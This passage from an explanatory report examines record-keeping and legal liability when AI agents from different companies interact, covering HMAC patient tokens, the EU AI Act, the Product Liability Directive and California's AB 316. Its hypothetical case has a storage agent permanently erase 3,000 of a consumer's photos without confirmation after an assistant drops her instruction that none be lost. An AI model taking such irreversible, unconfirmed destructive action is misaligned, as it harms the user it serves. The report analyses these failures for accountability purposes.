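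Reid and colleagues say that a signature shows the company committed itself to the record's accuracy, but doesn't prove that an action happened. The supplier could sign a segment stating that its agent checked the delivery date when it hadn't, or a segment that left out the booking, and the signature would still be valid.

Other companies' records can expose some of these gaps, because a message between two companies should appear in both of their logs.

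| Event | Who could sign a record of it | Would anyone notice if the supplier left it out? |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer's order | Manufacturer and supplier | Yes, from the manufacturer's segment |
| The supplier's stock check | Supplier | No |
| The supplier's agent's reading of "deadline" | Supplier | No |
| The booking | Supplier and carrier | Only if the carrier takes part |
| An order to a hidden foundry | Supplier and foundry | Only if the foundry takes part |

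Signed segments are therefore better evidence of what passed between companies than of what happened inside one. This seriously limits their use in the dispute over "deadline". If each agent had to record its interpretation, a missing entry would be noticeable, but the supplier would still decide what to write.

The framework could keep the signed segments private by storing only their hashes in the shared log and letting each company hold the text until a dispute. This would protect the supplier's margins, but the supplier could then lose the text or refuse to produce it. In either case, the hash would show that a record had existed but not what it contained.

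### Keyed hashes for matching records without names

Companies sometimes need to match records about a person without sending that person's name. *Distributed Agent Reasoning Across Independent Systems With Strict Data Locality* (Vaughan and Vaughan, 2025) describes a prototype in which a clinic, an insurer and a network of medical specialists each run an agent on their own system. The agents exchange short messages in ordinary language, and each can read only its own organisation's files.

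The clinic identifies the patient with a keyed hash, or HMAC. An ordinary hash would offer poor protection here. The clinic's sample patient numbers look like CLN-0001, so an outsider could hash all the numbers up to CLN-9999 almost instantly and see which result matched. An HMAC mixes a secret key into the calculation, and nobody without the key can test guesses this way. In the paper's notation, the clinic computes

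patientToken = HMACSHA256(secret_key, UPPER(TRIM(patientId)))

TRIM removes spaces from both ends, and UPPER converts letters to uppercase. Suppose the clinic's agent asks whether patient CLN-0001's insurance covers a treatment.

1. The clinic's software computes a token of 64 characters that begins 08528e90.
2. The clinic's agent sends the insurer the token with a summary of the patient's knee pain and the proposed treatment, but no name or patient number.
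3. The insurer's agent finds the same token in its own table, next to insurance number INS-441122 and the plan PLAN-A, and checks that plan's rules.
4. If it needs a medical opinion, it sends the summary to the specialist's agent without the token.
5. The specialist's agent replies, and the insurer's agent sends a combined answer to the clinic.

The same patient number always produces the same token, so the clinic and the insurer can match their records months later. But a small difference in how the number is written can break the match. "CLN0001", without the hyphen, gives a completely different token from "CLN-0001", although "cln-0001" gives the same one.

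The specialist's records are harder to link because the specialist never receives the token. If the patient later complained about the medical advice, an investigator would have to match the specialist's log with the insurer's by time and wording. That extra work is a reasonable trade-off for privacy in a small trial, but the matching could fail for a specialist who answers hundreds of similar questions about knees. A separate random number for each enquiry would link the two records without identifying the patient.

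Vaughan and Vaughan say the system has no shared identifiers, but the token is a shared identifier. They also say the insurer never reconstructs the patient's identity, but in their sample data the insurer keeps the token beside an insurance number, and a real insurer would know whose number that is. The token protects the patient from outsiders who see the message, but not from the insurer. Someone must also have matched patients to insurance numbers beforehand for the tokens to be in the insurer's table.

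The demonstration shows that the three systems can exchange messages and reach an answer. Vaughan and Vaughan ran it by hand a few times with five invented patients, and no clinician reviewed the advice. They didn't measure accuracy, speed, cost or reliability, or test whether an attacker could trick the agents or work out a patient's identity from the summaries.

In their own example, the insurer's agent replies that "conservative management" of the knee is not covered. The sample rules have no entry under that name, but all three plans cover physiotherapy, which the specialist's guidance includes in conservative management. The agent may have treated the missing entry as a refusal. The token could help an investigator find the records of this exchange, but it wouldn't show whether the answer was accurate.

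The pump manufacturer and its supplier could use the same method for orders. They would agree on a key, and each would use it to compute a token from the manufacturer's purchase order number, which the supplier has on file. A neutral investigator could match the tokens without learning the number. Unlike a trace ID, the token doesn't have to travel with the order, so the companies could create it after a dispute began. Using a different key for each trading partner would prevent two suppliers from comparing tokens to find out that they served the same customer.

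### Cost and uneven adoption

A `traceparent` header is 55 characters long, so it adds very little data to a request. Storing the records and paying people to connect the systems cost more, but none of these proposals includes measurements of those costs. W3C says recording every request becomes prohibitively expensive for busy services.

Keeping only a sample of records saves money but can make a shared identifier much less useful. If the manufacturer, the supplier and the carrier each kept one request in 100 at random, all three would have records for only about one order in a million. If the manufacturer used the flag in the header to mark the requests it kept, and the other two companies recorded those same requests, they would have complete records for one order in 100. Companies could also choose requests by applying the same rule to the random trace ID, so that they all keep the same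 ones. OpenTelemetry describes a draft update to Trace Context with a flag that indicates when the ID is random enough for this.

For purchases, it is probably better to keep every record. A manufacturer places far fewer orders than a busy website receives requests, and nobody can tell in advance which orders will be late. Kuehlewind and Birkholz reserve registration in a transparency log for consequential records, so a company wouldn't need a receipt each time an agent checked the weather.

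Uneven adoption is harder to overcome, because a company gains little from a linking system that its partners don't use. Trace Context works best in this situation. Even a supplier that keeps no traces can forward the header unchanged, so the manufacturer's and carrier's records will share a trace ID. But if the supplier doesn't sign its log, a federated audit will have a gap in the middle.

Reid and colleagues warn that companies using agents from Microsoft, AWS and Google may be unable to use the same infrastructure unless those vendors' systems work together. They add that no institution has clearly taken on connecting the vendors' identity systems.

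A marketplace or a large buyer could speed up adoption by requiring its business partners to use a particular format. This would have little effect on a carrier that the supplier's agent found in a public registry and may never use again.

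## Law: who must keep records, disclose them and pay for harm

Most methods of linking records work only if companies choose to use them. A law can require companies to keep their records or to show them to others, but these are separate duties. A duty to keep a log forbids a company from deleting it for a set time, while a duty to share it gives someone else, such as a customer or a regulator, the right to see it. A court can normally compel disclosure only after someone has brought a case, and a company can't hand over a log it never kept. If the supplier of the valve housings had only a duty to keep its log, it could refuse to show it to the manufacturer until a judge ordered it to.

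### Which AI systems count as high-risk

The European Union's AI Act applies its record-keeping duties to AI systems it classes as high-risk. Some systems are high-risk because of what companies use them for. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product already covered by EU safety law, such as a medical device.

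An agent that orders valve housings would almost certainly fall outside both groups. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, explains that an AI system meant only for automation or efficiency doesn't perform a safety function. The manufacturer would come under the high-risk rules if it used an agent to rank job applicants. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the European Commission has published draft guidelines on classification, which may clarify borderline uses.

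No company has to comply with the high-risk rules yet, because the amendment postponed them from 2 August 2026. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as one that ranks applicants, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council attribute the heavy compliance burden to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national supervision.

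### What the companies must log, and for how long

The EU AI Act places most duties on the "provider", which develops a system and markets it under its own name, and some on the "deployer", which uses the system. In an agent chain, the provider is usually the vendor and the deployer is usually the operator. Under the Act's article on scope, a vendor outside the EU must still comply if people use the system's output in the EU (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

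An operator can also take on the vendor's duties. If the pump manufacturer bought a general-purpose assistant and set it up to rank job applicants, the manufacturer would become the provider of a high-risk system. The original vendor would then have to supply documentation, describe known failures and give access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk use.

Article 12, the logging rule, requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the log must cover events that help identify risks or major changes to the system and help monitor how it works in use. The article doesn't require a copy of everything the model read. It lists minimum log contents only for one group of biometric systems, and these include the times of each use and the people who checked the result. Bauer Group's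 *Record-Keeping*, a draft company compliance guide, goes further than the law by presenting similar items as the minimum for every high-risk system.

Under Article 19, the vendor must keep the automatic logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control" (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Article 26 sets the same minimum for operators. If the manufacturer's agent rejected an applicant in January and the applicant complained in September, both companies might already have lawfully deleted their logs.

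According to datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act*, the Act also requires the vendor to tell operators how to collect and interpret the logs, and to give authorities access to them during an inquiry. These logging rules don't give the rejected applicant a right to read the logs, or one company in a chain a right to another company's logs.

### Agents that a system contacts only at run time

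Suppose the manufacturer's recruitment agent can't tell whether an applicant's foreign engineering diploma is valid, so it finds another company's diploma-checking agent in a public registry and asks it. The second agent wrongly replies that the diploma isn't recognised, and the recruitment agent rejects the applicant. The recruitment agent's log could show the question and the answer, but the reason for the mistake would be in the other company's log.

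The version of Article 25(4) in the European Commission's *Article 25* requires the vendor of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with any supplier whose models, tools or services are "used or integrated" in it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the vendor needs to comply with the Act, which could include the supplier's logs. Suppliers that publish tools under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model.

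The word "used" seems broad enough to cover the diploma agent, but the Act's explanatory text, in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 88*, describes inputs "incorporated by the provider into the AI system", and nobody at the vendor incorporated this agent. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, treats the question as open. He considers a written agreement infeasible when two systems connect only at run time, because the vendor may not know who the supplier is and the supplier may not know that a high-risk system is calling it.

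Schnurr recommends limiting the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the vendor concerning the high-risk system. Each supplier would then collect what it needs from its own suppliers, so information would pass along the existing chain of contracts. He acknowledges that Article 25(4) largely does not address those earlier links. In the diploma agent's case, there would be no contract to start from.

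CERRE, the research centre that published his paper, lists Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft among the members that gave the series support or input. Companies that supply digital services to many customers would benefit from a narrow duty. The practical difficulty is still real, because a vendor can't sign an agreement with a company its agent hasn't yet chosen. Until the law is clearer, the vendor could avoid the problem by letting its recruitment agent contact only companies on an approved list.

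The diploma agent may itself be a high-risk system if its vendor sells it for assessing job applicants. The vendor would then have to keep logs whether or not Article 25(4) applied. The agent is less likely to be high-risk if it checks diplomas for many purposes.

Without an agreement, the recruitment agent's vendor remains responsible for risks it can do little to investigate. It has to consider foreseeable misuse, which under the Act's definition can result from interaction with other AI systems. It also has to report and investigate serious incidents. As Schnurr points out, only Article 25(4) of the Act requires suppliers to help, and a vendor that relies on an outside service typically can't see that service's logs.

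### Software under the revised Product Liability Directive

The AI Act regulates how companies run high-risk systems. Liability law also covers ordinary systems, so a person who has suffered harm can use it more often. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for damage from a defective product even if they weren't careless. It replaces a 1985 directive and explicitly classes software as a product, whether customers run it on their own devices or use it over the internet. The developer of an agent therefore counts as a manufacturer.

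The new directive covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. An agent launched in 2025 could come under the new directive if its developer substantially changed it in a later update, because the law treats the changed version as a new product.

Member states must pass national laws to implement the directive by 9 December 2026 (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*). If a country is late, a consumer there generally can't use the directive itself against a private company, since directives bind states. National laws will also differ in places, because each country decides how to calculate compensation, whether to compensate distress, and how to obtain evidence from companies outside the lawsuit. For specific types of product, a country can also remove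 the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. In judging this, a court must consider the foreseeable effect of other products that connect to it. So a developer whose agent is designed to work with strangers' agents can't defend it just by showing that it was safe on its own.

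### A consumer's lost photographs

Elena, a consumer in the EU, asks her AI assistant to free up space in her online photo collection without losing any pictures. The assistant finds a photo-sorting agent in a public registry and asks it to "remove duplicates", without mentioning that no pictures may be lost. The photo agent selects 3,000 images that look alike, though many are different pictures of her children, and sends the list to a third company's storage agent. The storage agent erases them permanently without asking for confirmation. Elena has no backup and pays a specialist €1,000 to recover most of them.

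Three companies built and run the three agents, which all went on the market in 2027. The directive covers the destruction of private data, including the cost of recovery, so Elena can claim the €1,000. Compensation for her distress over the remaining pictures depends on national law. If she could have downloaded the pictures again for free, she would normally have had no financial loss to claim.

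Elena knows only the assistant company. The records that would explain the loss are with all three.

| Company | What its records could show | How Elena could obtain them |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant company | Her full request, the shortened instruction and the photo company's name | A disclosure order in a case against this company |
| Photo company | How its agent chose the pictures, and the storage company's name | A disclosure order if she also sues this company; otherwise, national rules on evidence from third parties |
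| Storage company | The command to erase the files and any missing confirmation | The same as for the photo company |

To get a disclosure order, Elena must present enough evidence to make her claim plausible. Her original request and the empty folders might be enough. The court can then require the assistant company to disclose relevant evidence it has and to present it in an understandable form. The judge must limit the order to what is necessary and can protect trade secrets, for example by letting Elena see only a redacted version.

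If the assistant company refuses to produce its records, the court must presume that its product was defective, though the company can try to disprove this. The presumption doesn't apply if the company fails to produce the storage company's log, which it never had. Elena may therefore have to use each company's records to find the next company.

A company that keeps no log may also avoid the presumption, because it has nothing to withhold. The court would presume a defect if the law required the company's product to be able to log and it couldn't. But the AI Act wouldn't require logs here, since sorting holiday pictures isn't a high-risk use. Elena could still ask the court to presume a defect, or a link between the defect and her loss, if technical complexity made proof excessively difficult. She would have to show that the defect or link was likely.

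An injured person has three years to sue, counted from when they knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Their right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market. Even a company that must keep logs for six months could delete them long before either period ends.

### Which of the three companies would pay Elena

The assistant company's product may be defective because it dropped her condition. If so, the company is liable for that defect. Whether it is also liable for defects in the other two agents depends on control. Under the directive, a manufacturer is liable for a defective connected component if it authorised or consented to the connection. Merely making a connection technically possible isn't consent.

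If the assistant company had advertised the photo agent as one of its features, Elena would have a strong argument that the company consented. If the assistant chose the agent from a registry, the outcome in court is less clear, because the company built software to make such choices but nobody there approved this one. Elena could sue the other companies directly, since their agents are products too, but she would first have to find them.

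If the court finds more than one company liable for the same damage, they are jointly and severally liable, so Elena can collect the full €1,000 from any one of them. That company can then seek contributions from the others under national law. She doesn't have to prove how much of the damage each caused, though she still needs grounds for holding each company liable. The companies can't use their terms of service to limit her claim, and the storage company's mistake doesn't reduce what the assistant company owes her.

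The companies may still need one another's logs to work out how much of the compensation each should pay. The split may depend on contracts as well as fault, because a small software firm can agree in advance with the manufacturer of a larger product that includes its software that it won't have to contribute.

### Losses outside the directive

The directive protects people rather than companies and excludes purely financial loss, so the pump manufacturer couldn't use it to recover the cost of its lost weekend shift. The manufacturer would have to rely on its contract with the supplier or another part of national law. But if a cracked housing injured someone, that person could claim against the pump manufacturer and, if the housing was defective, against the foundry that made it.

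Elena would also lose her claim for the data if she sold some of the same photographs professionally. The European Parliament and Council exclude data that people use for work, even if they also use it privately. They exclude physical property only if people use it exclusively for work.

Copying data without destroying it doesn't by itself give rise to a claim under this directive. If the storage agent had sent Elena's pictures to a stranger and left the originals intact, she would have to seek a remedy under data-protection law, as would people whose emails postmark-mcp copied.

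### California's AB 316

California's narrower law, AB 316, has been in force since 1 January 2026 and prevents defendants from blaming the AI system's autonomy for the harm. It applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI alleged to have caused the harm (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) presents the law as a simple guardrail that will hold up as the technology changes.

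If Elena lived in California, AB 316 would stop the assistant company from arguing that it owed her nothing because its assistant had chosen the photo agent by itself. The law wouldn't make the company automatically liable, though. Elena would still need a legal basis for her claim, such as carelessness or a defective product, and the company could still argue that it couldn't have foreseen the loss or that its assistant hadn't caused it.

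It could also present evidence that the photo and storage companies were at fault. According to the California Legislature's analysis, late amendments clarified which defences and evidence remain available. Under AB 316, each company can therefore still blame the others. The law also doesn't require anyone to keep or share logs, so Elena would have to obtain them through California's ordinary court procedures.

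### Srinivasan's argument about several providers

Anita Srinivasan, a master's student in law, argues on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's site that AB 316 assumes one AI system with an identifiable developer. She writes that the law doesn't specify which company loses the defence when agents from several companies choose one another. But the law covers any defendant that developed, modified or used the AI, which suggests that none of Elena's three companies could blame its agent's autonomy. Srinivasan's argument is stronger on how a court should divide responsibility among them.

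She identifies difficulties with three existing doctrines.

- Product liability distinguishes the maker of a component from the company that assembles the finished product. In Elena's case the assistant did the assembling while it ran, and its developer never selected the parts.
- An employer can be liable for what an employee does at work, under a rule called respondeat superior. Applying this to agents requires a principal who authorised the action, but no person chose the storage agent.
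- Several wrongdoers can share liability for one harm. To divide it, a court needs evidence of what each contributed, and Elena may not have the messages that passed between the agents.

Some scholars think existing law can deal with AI agents. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* summarises Herbosch's argument for targeted refinements. Herbosch compares the difficulty of proving what an AI system caused with problems courts already handle in medical malpractice cases. *Acting with AI* (2026) claims instead that the legal frameworks for assigning responsibility are breaking down as AI systems become agents.

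The comparison with medicine helps with one part of Elena's case. A court could hear experts on whether a careful developer would let an agent erase 3,000 files without confirmation. But the experts would need to know which agent received which instruction, and if the log is missing, a new theory of causation wouldn't provide that information.

### Her proposals applied to Elena's case

Srinivasan would require a record of every handover between agents, with the instructions received, the output, and the agent's identity and developer. This would show that Elena's condition was in her request but missing from the message to the photo agent, and it would lead her to the storage company. The record might not show why the photo agent mistook different pictures for duplicates. Srinivasan's proposal also leaves open who could read the records before a lawsuit, so lawmakers would have to add a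 duty to share them.

She lists three options for dividing liability without choosing between them. Suppose Elena's loss in California was $1,000, and a court with all the logs put 20% of the fault on the assistant company, 30% on the photo company and 50% on the storage company.

| Rule | If all three can pay | If the storage company is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | Elena can collect $1,000 from any of them; that company then seeks the others' shares | Elena still gets $1,000, and the other two cover the missing $500 |
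| Proportional fault | Elena gets $200, $300 and $500 from the three companies | Elena gets $500 |
| Presumption that the coordinating agent's developer is primarily responsible | The assistant company pays $1,000 unless it rebuts the presumption | The same |

The last row assumes that "primary" responsibility means initially paying the whole sum. Srinivasan doesn't define the term, and a legislature could give it a weaker meaning.

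Proportional fault is the fairest rule for a company that made only a small mistake, but it depends most on complete records. Without the storage company's log, a court would have little basis for setting that company's share of the fault at 50% rather than 10%, and Elena would lose any share she couldn't collect. Joint liability protects Elena better, but she must still prove that the company she sues is liable.

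The presumption would be easiest for her to use, because she already knows whose assistant she asked. It would also give the assistant company a reason to work only with agents whose developers had promised to share their logs, since it would need them to rebut the presumption. That could make it harder for small or new developers to find customers. If the photo and storage companies expected the assistant company to pay, they would have less reason to be careful unless it could recover money from them.

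A legislature would also have to define "coordinating agent". The assistant coordinated the job as a whole, but the photo agent chose the storage agent and gave it the list. In the valve housing order, the purchasing and sales agents negotiated as equals for companies with opposing interests. A rule that presumed the manufacturer responsible because its agent sent the first message would settle who pays for the lost shift, regardless of which agent misunderstood "deadline".
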